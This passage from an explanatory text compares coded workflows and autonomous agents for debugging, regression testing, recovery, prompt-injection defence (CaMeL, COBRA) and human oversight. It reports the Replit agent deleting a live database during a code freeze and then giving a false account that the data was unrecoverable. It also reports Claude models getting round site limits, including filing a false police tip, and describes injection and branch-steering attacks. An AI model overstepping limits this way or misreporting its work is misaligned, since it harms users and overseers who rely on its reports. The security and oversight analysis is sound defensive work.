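Suppose the shop's payment tool has no rule about dates, and a member of staff notices a $60 refund for a toaster that arrived eleven weeks earlier. The policy allows 30 days, and the records contain no sign that the system looked at the policy before it paid. Debugging this fault involves four tasks:

1. Reproduce it, so that the developer can watch it happen.
2. Locate the part of the system that caused it.
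3. Repair that part.
4. Show that the repair works and hasn't broken anything else.

### The missing check in a workflow

If the shop uses a workflow like Google's, a model decides whether the customer is eligible and has a tool for looking up the policy. The log contains the model's reply, "eligible", but no lookup. The developer can turn this reply into a unit test, a short program that checks one part of a larger one. The test replaces the model with a stand-in that always gives the recorded reply:

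```
model = stand_in(reply = "eligible", tool_calls = none)
result = handle_refund(toaster_order, model)
check that result contains no payment
```

The test fails because the program pays. Since the test never calls a real model, it will fail the same way every time until someone changes the code. Qi and colleagues list such tests as an advantage of keeping control in code. They add that a failure can be traced to the return value of a named call, rather than to one turn in a fifty-step transcript. Here the developer can see that the eligibility call received the right order and returned the wrong answer.

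The developer fixes the fault by writing code that looks up the policy and compares the dates before any payment. The test then passes, and the developer reruns it with all the program's other tests, which takes seconds and uses no tokens.

Software can do part of the search for faults in ordinary code. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) describes a tool that traces a failing test back through the program's execution. The tool needs a median of 40 minutes of machine time per failure but no model calls.

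### What stays hard in a workflow

A stand-in tests the code around the model, but it can't measure how often the real model gives a wrong reply. If the developer had fixed the fault by rewording the eligibility prompt, they would have needed to call the real model repeatedly to see whether the new wording worked.

Wrong answers in the right format are also hard to notice. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a traditional program throws an exception at the point of failure, whereas an agent can fail silently. A model call inside a workflow can fail silently too. If it returns the wrong order number, the shop may learn of the mistake only when someone complains.

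Some faults come from how calls combine. One prompt might ask for a one-line summary of the complaint and get one that leaves out the delivery date. The next prompt might tell the model to treat an order as recent unless the summary indicates otherwise. The model follows both prompts, but the shop still pays for an old toaster. The developer has to read the two prompts together to find the fault.

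Finding a fault requires seeing the exact text that reached the model. Anthropic warns that frameworks, the toolkits many developers use to build these systems, often add layers that obscure the prompts and replies and make debugging harder. It says that wrong assumptions about how a framework works internally are a common source of errors among Anthropic's customers. Ronacher (2025), a developer who builds agents, reported that the abstractions in such toolkits break down once an agent starts using real tools.

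### The missing check in an agent

If an agent paid for the toaster, the trace might contain an order lookup, a payment and a message to the customer, but no policy check. The developer can run the agent again on the same message, but the agent may check the policy this time. If it skips the check in one out of every 1,000 runs on average, the developer needs about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

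The trace shows that the agent paid without a lookup, but not why. The model's explanation may be inaccurate, and the cause may come well before the payment. *AgentTether* (2026) examined failed runs of a bank's customer-service agent, using a list of the actions each task required. In 62 of 78 runs, the first required action that the agent got wrong came before the one where the failure became visible. The median distance was four required steps, and the longest was 26.

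The cause may also be outside the run. *TRACE* (2026) includes a planted fault much like the shop's. An agent's instruction file set the limit for the standard payment route at $50,000, although company policy had lowered it to $25,000. The agent therefore sent a $45,000 invoice down the wrong route, and later ignored data showing that the invoice needed a review and that approval was still pending. A developer who looked only for the first strange action would find the routing decision, but the line that needs correcting is in the instruction file.

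The repair is often a change of wording, such as "Always look up the policy before paying." The new wording could also make the agent reject a late refund that a manager has already approved, or look up the refund policy when a customer only asks where a parcel is. Anthropic notes that improving a prompt for one kind of input can make it worse for others. In the workflow, the date comparison affects only requests that reach that line of code.

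### Developers and long traces

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) measured how well people can find faults from an agent's records. It introduced a debugger that shows a run as two parallel conversations, one between the harness and the model and the other between the harness and the tools. The debugger can pause a live agent before or after a call and lets the developer edit the prompt or tool request before continuing. It also shows how the agent's files changed at each step.

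The study had twelve participants, all computer science students and half of them doctoral candidates. Six used the debugger on recorded runs, and six read the raw logs in an ordinary editor. They had 12 minutes to find each of two bugs. The raw-log group succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts. The debugger group succeeded in 6 of 10, after the researchers excluded one member who already knew the agents. In one case, a tool reported that it had changed a file when it hadn't. This was visible in the debugger, which displayed the files themselves.

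The debugger helped much less with understanding what an agent had done. On questions about a third run, the groups scored 67% with it and 64% without it. Both bugs were in the harness, so the study measured how well people find ordinary programming errors using an agent's trace. It didn't test whether they could work out why a model chose a bad step.

The study didn't cover repairs either, and neither did the one in *DiLLS* (2026), which tested another tool for exploring agents' behavior. Participants in the *DiLLS* study suggested repairs but didn't try them, because debugging would have taken too long for a session. These studies therefore don't show how many hours a company would save by choosing one arrangement over the other.

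### Replaying a recorded run

A harness that has recorded every model reply and tool result can replay a run by feeding them back into its own code in the original order, without calling the model or the tools. This reliably reproduces bugs in the harness without repeating actions such as paying a customer.

To investigate the model's choice, the developer has to call the model again. In the toaster case, the harness can rebuild the context as it was just before the payment request, so each trial takes one call instead of a whole run. The developer can then request the next step 200 times with the old description of the payment tool and 200 times with a new one, and count how often the model asks for the policy.

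Changing one thing in an agent's run and letting it continue can provide better evidence of what caused a failure than reading the trace. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that someone who labels a finished trace can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it. They want researchers to restore the state of a run, change one thing in the history the model receives, and let the agent continue. They cite an experiment on mathematics and logic problems that moved a wrong claim, word for word, from the model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a memory store. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

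Replay with recorded results works only while the agent repeats the steps of its original run. If the model now looks up the policy and didn't do so originally, there is no recorded result to return. The developer then needs a working copy of the shop's systems, which may behave differently from the real ones.

Even a restored copy can differ from the original in ways that are easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state five times and continued each copy with a fixed program instead of a model. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed.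 Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original run.

The final scores were the same in all these continuations, so checking only the outcome would not have revealed the problem. Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed it either. A developer who relies on replay should therefore compare an unedited replay with the original run before changing anything.

### Locating the step that went wrong

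Because traces are long, researchers have tried using models to find the step that caused a failure. Much of this work builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, meaning the earliest wrong step whose correction would have led to success.

The original study tried three ways of having a model find the error in a trace: reading the whole trace at once, going through it step by step, and repeatedly deciding which half contained the error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods again with a newer model, GLM-5.2. The model found the exact step in 17.9% of runs when it read the whole trace, 27.2% when it went step by step, and 31.5% when it repeatedly chose a half.

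Deng and colleagues' own method identifies which earlier information each step used. It then picks out suspicious steps, traces where each one's information came from and what it affected, and has a model choose the one at fault. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of successful films at step 12. At step 16, another agent left out a film when comparing that table with a second one, and step 19 gave the wrong total. The method correctly chose step 16. Overall, it found the exact step in 52.7% of runs and the responsible agent in 72.3%.

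Results on other benchmarks range from much better to much worse. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting one error. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program to rank the steps of that benchmark's text-based runs by their wording. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures that arose naturally, and *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 from much longer runs, averaging 156 steps.

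| Benchmark | Source of the errors | Exact step found | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Agents' own | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro, 300 runs | Inserted | 80.3% | Deng and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro, 6,257 runs | Inserted | 90.9% | Duan and colleagues |
| TraceElephant (Chen and colleagues) | Agents' own | 33.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| LongRCA Bench | Agents' own | 24.1% | Zhang and colleagues |

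Duan and colleagues' program was also tested on Chen and colleagues' natural failures, where it was only 27.1% accurate. It had far fewer examples to learn from there, but inserted errors also seem easier to find for reasons unrelated to diagnosis. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that a simple classifier that saw only one step at a time could identify 95% to 100% of the inserted errors in two of the systems in *Who&When Pro*. In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. Models trained on those runs scored almost 100%, then lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

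The results on natural failures are therefore a better guide for a developer, and they get worse in long runs. Zhang and colleagues used the same model to test five existing methods on Who&When and on their own benchmark, which has longer runs. Accuracy was 30% to 36% on Who&When and 3% to 13% on their benchmark. One of the five, *FALAT* (2026), had reported 46.0% and 29.1% on the two parts of Who&When, but found only 2.8% of the errors in the longer runs. The benchmarks also cover different subjects, so length may not explain the whole drop.

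People also often disagree about which step was at fault. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Experts then settled the disagreements.

Faults are hard to locate partly because a run may not have a single responsible step. If one agent skips the policy check on a refund and a second agent, which reviews payments, approves it, either could be to blame. Chen and colleagues would choose the reviewer, because the shop could still have avoided the payment until that approval. Zhang and colleagues would choose the earliest error that nobody repaired.

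Developers can improve their chances of finding the faulty step by recording what each model call received as well as what it returned. Chen and colleagues' best method that only reads the record found the exact step in about 30% of runs with complete traces, but in 17% without the inputs and the description of the system. Letting the method rerun parts of the system raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. These figures assume that the developer knows the right answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy was 26.1% from reading the record alone and 27.6% with reruns.

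Finding the step is only the second of the four tasks. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that it doesn't show how to correct the fault or whether a proposed change would work. Imperfect diagnoses can still be useful. When Deng and colleagues gave their diagnoses to a system that rewrites an agent's instructions, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the same system ran without them.

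### How many runs a regression test needs

A regression test checks whether a change has made something worse. In ordinary code, one failed test usually shows that it has. When the software uses a model, the change may not be to blame, because the same failure may have occurred some of the time before it. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends 93% of support tickets to the right place on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider has updated the model. No test detects the drop, and the company learns of it from complaints.

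A drop that large is easy to detect with repeated runs, but smaller drops are much harder to detect. Suppose the shop's agent succeeds in 95% of runs, and a new prompt lowers this to 90%. In 20 runs, the new version has a 39% chance of failing at most once, which would look like no change. The shop might also reject a harmless new prompt, because even an agent that still succeeds 95% of the time has a 26% chance of failing at least twice in 20 runs.

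The number of runs needed depends on how often the shop is willing to be wrong. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. In a normal distribution, these correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84. The number of runs for each version, *n*, is then approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.90)² = 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025 ≈ 430

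The terms 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.90 × 0.10 measure how much the result of a single run varies in each version. The denominator is the square of the drop, so detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many runs.

| Change in success rate | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 93% to 71% | About 45 |
| 95% to 85% | About 140 |
| 95% to 90% | About 430 |
| 95% to 94% | About 8,200 |

The shop can reduce the 430 runs per version in several ways. If it tests only for a drop, rather than a change in either direction, it needs about 340. If long experience has already established the old version's 95% success rate, about 150 runs of the new version are enough. Giving both versions the same requests also helps when results are consistent. In the best case, where the new prompt causes failures on 5% of requests and changes no other result, about 155 requests are enough.

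The requests should also vary. Running one message 430 times measures only how the agent handles that message, and a new prompt may cause failures on others.

Testing at this scale is affordable for refunds. 860 runs would use about 4.4 million tokens, at the 5,152 tokens per run in Google's illustration. The same number of runs would use about 1.7 billion tokens for a COBOL translation that takes 2 million tokens per run.

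A workflow needs as many trials as an agent to detect the same drop in the performance of one of its model calls, but each trial can be a single call with a recorded order as input. An agent needs a complete run for each trial because a new prompt can affect any step.

Repeated runs are least practical for rare faults. If the agent skipped the policy check in one in every 1,000 runs, the shop would need about 3,000 runs without a skip to be 95% confident that a new prompt had lowered the rate. If the developer puts the date check inside the payment tool instead, a unit test with one late order can show that the tool rejects it. That test doesn't cover what the agent does after the rejection.

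## Recovery from failure and limits on harm

When the payment tool rejects a late refund, the agent still has to handle the case. It might tell the customer about the time limit or ask a member of staff. It might also issue store credit for the same amount if nobody has blocked the store credit tool.

Engineers use "resilience" to mean both the ability to continue when something unexpected happens, such as a tool failure, and the ability to keep a failure small, so that one wrong step doesn't empty an account. A model that controls its own steps can help with the first because it can try another method when the usual one fails. But this can hurt the second, since someone may have blocked the usual method on purpose. A fixed program has no other method to try, so it stops, possibly with the job half done.

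### Restarting a coded workflow

Suppose the server crashes after the refund program has made the payment but before it has written to the customer. If the program starts again from the beginning, it pays twice, but if it never restarts, the customer gets no message.

A checkpoint is a saved record of a program's progress from which it can resume. Durable execution makes this automatic. The software that runs the workflow stores the result of each completed step in a log that survives a crash. After a restart, it runs the program's code again from the top, but when a step's result is in the log, it uses that result instead of repeating the step. The program soon returns to the point where it stopped and writes the letter. This works only if the code takes the same path again, so anything that could vary, including every model call, has to be a logged step. Once the log contains the reply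 "eligible", the restarted program reads that reply instead of calling the model again.

The server could also crash after the bank has accepted the payment but before the log records it. The restarted program would then repeat the payment. To prevent this, the program sends a unique label, called an idempotency key, with each payment. If the payment service receives the same label twice, it returns the first result and doesn't pay again. Ordinary retries need the same protection, because a connection can fail before or after the payment goes through, and the program can't detect which happened.

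With that protection, retries deal with most temporary faults. If a tool fails at random in 20% of calls, a program that needs ten calls completes them all without a failure only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. If it can try each call up to five times, it succeeds (1 − 0.2⁵)¹⁰, or 99.7%, of the time. Retries don't fix permanent faults. If a supplier renames a field in its order records, all five attempts fail, and the program can recover only if someone has already written code to handle the change. An agent might find the new name in the error message and carry on.

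### Restarting an agent

No code lists an agent's steps, so a restarted agent can work out where it stopped only from the record of what it has done. In April 2026, Anthropic explained how it had rebuilt its Managed Agents service around that record. At first, the session log, the harness and the sandbox were all in one container, a self-contained environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost.

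Containers that merely stopped responding were also a problem. From outside, engineers could see only a stream of events, in which a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and an offline container all looked the same. To learn more, they would have had to open a command line inside the container, but containers often held customer data, so in practice engineers couldn't debug them.

Anthropic then separated the three parts. The harness now treats the sandbox as a tool. If the sandbox fails, the harness reports a tool error to the model, and if the model tries again, the service can build a new container from a standard recipe. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the session log and resumes from the last event. Sessions also start faster because they no longer wait for a container they may not need, and the median wait for the first token fell by about 60%.

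Code restarts the harness, but the model's output determines whether the work in a dead sandbox continues. As in a workflow, the harness can crash after a payment but before logging it. The new context then omits the payment, and the model may request it again. The shop's payment tool should therefore build the idempotency key from the order number, since the model might write a different key for the second request.

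### How agents cope with failing tools

Rabanser and colleagues tested how well agents keep working when tools fail. They injected faults into outside services, authentication and tool calls with a probability of 20%, then divided each agent's accuracy with faults by its accuracy without them, capping the score at 1. An agent that solves 80% of tasks normally and 76% with faults would score 0.95. Most of the 15 models scored close to 1, but the test covered only some of the faults that agents meet in practice, and other harnesses might give different results.

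These scores seem to conflict with the experiment by Balaji and colleagues, in which an agent with the whole procedure in its prompt did much worse when a tool failed. Newer models may explain some of the difference, but the two tests also reward different behavior. Rabanser and colleagues count whether the agent finishes the task despite the fault, whereas the procedure in Balaji's experiment required the agent to stop. An agent that tends to keep going after a fault could therefore do well on Rabanser's test and badly on Balaji's.

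Fault robustness also doesn't measure how much damage an agent does. Rabanser and colleagues score damage separately, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for minor, medium and severe violations. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4%. A shop would prefer the second agent if "severe" meant exposing every customer's address. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averages can hide rare disasters, and they recommend treating safety as a hard constraint.

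### A simple controller above a complex one

Engineers had to contain complex software long before language models. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes a design for systems whose best software is too complicated to verify fully. The design pairs a complex controller, which performs better and runs most of the time, with a simple one that engineers understand well enough to trust. Separate code monitors the system and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the system back to safety. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, which has a secondary flight controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

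The design depends on the trusted code taking over in time. An aircraft usually passes through recoverable states before it is in serious trouble. A bank transfer may have no recoverable stage, so the trusted code has to act before the money leaves. The trusted code also has to be simpler than the software it overrides, or engineers gain nothing by trusting it. A payment function that compares an amount with the price paid meets both conditions.

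Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a safeguard against models escaping their testing environment. A classifier, which is a program that sorts actions into categories, looks for escape attempts. If it flags an action, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. It intervenes at the right moment, before the call runs, but it can miss attempts, and engineers can't check it by reading one line of code as they can with the payment function.

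Sha's simple controller can also keep the aircraft flying, whereas a payment function that only refuses leaves the customer without an answer. The shop's nearest equivalent is to refuse the payment and pass the case to staff.

### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Replit lets customers build software by describing what they want. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change.

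SaaStr's own account shows that the freeze existed only as instructions to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters. The team also hadn't realised that the development and live apps shared one database. After some queries returned empty results, the agent ran destructive commands on the live data. It later told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. An ordinary recovery function kept the damage small, although the agent's false report almost stopped him from using it.

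Separate databases would have stopped the deletion if the agent's credentials had worked only for the development copy. Tom's Hardware quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying the company had begun to separate them "to prevent this categorically". According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads a copy of it instead.

This limit makes the agent somewhat less useful. A user who wants to correct a wrong address in the live data has to turn on editing and do it by hand. Changes to the database's structure take effect only when the user publishes the app. Before that, Replit flags any changes that could remove data, and the user has to approve them. These inconveniences are small compared with losing a database. A user could still lose data when publishing, by approving the removal of a column without noticing.

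Separate databases don't enforce a code freeze, though. Replit also announced a planning-only mode, but SaaStr doubted it would enforce a freeze. An enforceable freeze would remove the agent's permission to change files until a person restored it. The agent couldn't build anything during the freeze, as the user had asked.

### Claude on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* says that Anthropic describes most of this as persistence, in which the model works around a restriction when it can't finish the task as given. Each case would have needed a different limit:

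| What a model did | A limit in code that could have stopped it | What the limit would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted real forms, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police | Block requests that send data to live sites | The model can't use search pages and calculators that work through forms |
| Used a flaw to run commands on a university's server after an analysis tool returned an error | Allow only approved operations on each site | Someone has to list the operations, and the calculation may remain unfinished |
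| Used access tokens to reach public data that normally costs money | Block direct requests to the servers behind web pages | The model also loses a quick way to get free data |
| Used link shorteners to get around a limit on the length of web addresses | Check the full address behind each short link | Each link takes longer to open, and long addresses remain blocked |

The police tip shows how a list of instructions can leave a gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of them about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. A block on all form submissions would have stopped the tip even if the developer hadn't thought of police websites. In another evaluation, the instructions told the model to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times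 because it expected another confirmation page.

The link-shortener case is different because Anthropic already had a limit in code, which checked the length of an address to block unwanted actions. A short link passed this check and still led to the long address. A coded limit restricts only the property it checks, so developers should check the effect they care about wherever they can.

Anthropic chose a much broader limit and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This would have prevented every case that arose in an evaluation, but it also keeps Anthropic from observing how its models behave on live sites. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. Anthropic also built tools to detect and block such actions, and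 in tests they blocked all the reported cases. Anthropic presumably had these cases in mind when it built the tools, so the test results are weaker evidence than they seem. The company is also fixing training environments that rewarded models for working around restrictions.

*Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) quotes Anthropic's assessment that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police department's spam filter caught the false tip, but Anthropic did not discover the tip until September 28, more than two months after the model sent it. If the model had submitted something harmful, a review of the transcripts would have come too late to prevent the harm.

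### What a workflow graph blocks

Someone can also cause a failure deliberately. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in something a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to get the model to follow the attacker's instructions. The model cannot reliably distinguish these from the instructions of the person it works for, since both arrive as text in the same context.

Google presents its workflow graphs as a defence against messages that manipulate a model. In its example, a customer's message tells an agent to ignore its instructions and issue a refund. An agent with a refund tool might comply. Google argues that a manipulated model in a workflow can't cause unauthorised actions because the graph has no edges that lead to them.

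This is true of actions that are missing from the graph. If no step changes a customer's password, no reply from the model can change one. But the refund graph in Google's example has an edge from the eligibility decision to the payment, so if a manipulated model replies "true", the code pays the refund. The program follows a permitted path, and an engineer who looked only at the order of the steps would find nothing wrong.

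The step that sends the email has a similar weakness. The model calls the email tool itself, so manipulated text that reaches this step might change the message or the recipient.

Security researchers distinguish between control flow, meaning which actions can run and in what order, and data flow, meaning which values reach those actions and decide between branches. Google's graph protects control flow. To protect data flow, the shop needs code that checks the date and amount, just as it does to guard against a model's ordinary errors. A manipulated reply could then still approve a refund, but only one that passed those checks.

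### Separating the plan from untrusted text

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, protects both. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025 at Google DeepMind. Like the programs that a model writes before they run, it relies on a plan that exists before the data arrives. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model receives the trusted user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It never receives untrusted text.
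2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a name or a summary.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The labels carry over to anything the program computes from that value.
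5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose an employee asks for a summary of a complaint to go to the returns team. The plan might be:

```
complaint = read_message(order = 4417)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this complaint", complaint)
send_message("returns team", summary)
```

If the complaint contains a prompt injection, the quarantined model may write a misleading summary. The injection can't add a payment, because the plan doesn't contain one and the complaint never reaches the model that writes plans.

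A refund is harder to protect because the customer's message is the untrusted text. Tallam and Miller (2025) say in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL by default rejects any tool call whose inputs depend on untrusted data, so it would block the refund if the order number came from the customer's message. The shop could instead take the number from the customer's logged-in account, or write a policy that accepts the number in the message once code has confirmed that the order belongs to this customer.

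### The price of the separation

Tallam and Miller report that under that strict policy, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that in a rerun of CaMeL's published code, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). The paper's own system, which keeps the usual agent loop, completed 59, though it didn't stop every attack. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test setup, which may account for part of the difference from the 67%.

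*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct estimate. It tested five models with and without CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance and monitoring tasks, in which one agent delegates work to others. CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Some of this drawback comes from planning without seeing any results. Before a tool has run, the privileged model has to write the code that will read the tool's output, so it needs to know the exact format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the output format to every tool description. In *AgentOrch*, workflows that models wrote in advance had much the same weakness. Better planning could therefore reduce the drawback without weakening the protection.

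Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the benefit on a separate benchmark, a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacks per model:

| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With CaMeL extended to the whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
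| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On these figures, a company that uses GPT-5.5 would give up some task success by adopting CaMeL, for no measurable gain in security. But the benchmark uses fixed attacks, and real attackers adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite large-scale tests in which adaptive attacks succeeded against every leading model. CaMeL's guarantee about which actions can run doesn't depend on how well a model resists manipulation, so it is more useful where a single successful attack would do great harm.

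The few attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent exploited the way agents hand work to each other. One agent may include text from an untrusted source in its request to another. The second agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so the text reaches the model that writes its plan. A team of agents can therefore be insecure even when each agent is secure alone. The extended version sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than 1 point with the two strongest models.

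### Plans with many branches

A fixed plan is harder to write for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the planner can't know what will appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to this work by having the model plan for many possible screens. CaMeL's plans averaged about 4 branches for AgentDojo and about 40 for computer use. Roughly half the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld.

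More branches also give an attacker more permitted paths to choose from. Foerster and colleagues call this kind of attack branch steering, and the false approval in Google's refund graph works the same way. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 101 tasks to measure it. Attacks succeeded in 94.4% of cases against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with a separate planner, so a fixed plan gave very little protection.

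Before the run begins, their own system, COBRA, limits which sites and tools each branch may use and which values it may send. Ordinary code then checks every outgoing web request and tool call against these limits. If the plan needs a critical value that no trusted source can supply, COBRA asks the user. No attack in the benchmark succeeded, and COBRA wrongly blocked something in 4 of 138 harmless cases. It kept 97% of the usefulness of the agent with a separate planner, but the results of Foerster and colleagues suggest that this agent may already do less than an ordinary one.

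COBRA resembles Sha's design in that simple code can override a complex model. However, a model writes the limits that the code enforces, so if that model allows a branch too much, the code will enforce the wrong limit.

Nikolaou and colleagues check the plan itself before any tool runs. Their software converts the plan into a map of every path it could take and tests rules against that map. One of their rules is

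AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path". The rule requires that whenever the plan sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount depends on untrusted data. AF means that something must eventually happen on every path. The rule AF(customer_informed) would have caught the mistake in Google's graph, which closes a refused claim without telling the customer. When a plan breaks a rule, the software returns the offending path, and the model can repair the plan before any tool calls run. The map simplifies loops, so the software may reject some safe plans.

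None of these checks can verify that a customer's kettle leaks. If the shop pays based on a customer's description, a false one can lead to a payment whether it manipulates the model or just misleads it. Code can still limit the total loss. With a cap of $2,000 a day on automatic refunds, the shop would lose the price of about 57 kettles at $35 each before staff had to review the next request. After a product recall, the same cap would leave honest customers waiting for staff.

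## What people can understand and oversee

Once the refund system reaches its daily cap, a member of staff has to review the next request. That person may want to know what the system can do, what it is doing with this request, and why it decided earlier ones as it did. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly divides oversight into auditing a system before using it, monitoring it while it runs, and investigating afterwards if something goes wrong.

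### Before, during and after a run

| What a person wants to know | Workflow | Agent | Program that a model wrote in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: what can it do? | The graph contains every step and path | The tools and permissions set outer limits, but the order of steps is open | The code contains every step and path, if someone reads it |
| During: what is it doing? | The current step in the graph | The latest tool call, whose purpose may be unclear | The current line of code |
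| After: why did it do that? | Clear for decisions in code, unclear for decisions inside a model call | The trace contains the events, but not the cause of each choice | Clear from the code, though nobody may know why the model wrote that rule |

A workflow is also easier to follow while it runs, because its steps are known beforehand and a screen can display "step 3 of 5". An agent's trace shows each tool call as it happens, but the employee has to judge whether the call makes sense. In the kettle case, the agent looked up order 4417 although the customer had mentioned only order 4630. Someone who hadn't read the first result might have taken this for a mistake.

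A decision is easier to explain afterwards if code made it than if a model did. If code refused a refund because the order arrived 41 days ago and the limit is 30, the rule and the two numbers fully explain the refusal. If a model call in the same workflow returned "not eligible", the workflow's graph shows that this reply led to the refusal, but not why the model gave it. A workflow that leaves important decisions to model calls can therefore be hard to explain even when its graph is simple.

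### How developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use programming agents at work. Twelve of them used agents every day, and thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. The interviews took place by video in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. The researchers didn't give the developers a definition of oversight. They asked what each person did before, during and after an agent's work, and grouped the answers into four kinds of activity:

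| Activity | What developers did | What they found difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete | Many felt they had little control over how the agent worked |
| Planning with the agent | Agreed on a plan, split up the task, supplied pieces of code | Judging how much detail the agent needed |
| Watching the agent work | Glanced at its log, stopped runs that took unusually long | Getting the agent back on track after a mistake |
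| Reviewing the result | Compared the old and new code, ran tests | Understanding code they hadn't written |

The developers rarely watched their agents work, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers had already split the work into small tasks that finished quickly. When an agent went wrong, one developer found that giving it a new explanation didn't help, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

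The developers discussed reviewing the result more than any other activity. When code had to fit into a large existing system, one developer read and approved every line, and another reviewed an agent's work more strictly than a colleague's. For prototypes, some put no limits on what the agent did. Several had trouble reviewing the code because there was so much of it and it was unfamiliar. One spent a long time just trying to change a font size. If a developer asked for a correction, the agent might also change other parts of the program, and the developer would have to start the review again.

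They coped by using four shortcuts, each of which works only under certain conditions:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate description of what it had done. This would be safe in a workflow, where the plan is the code that runs. An agent's plan is only text in its context, and the model may depart from it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The refund program that counts from the wrong date would pass many tests. Some of the developers recognised that this shortcut is only as good as the tests.
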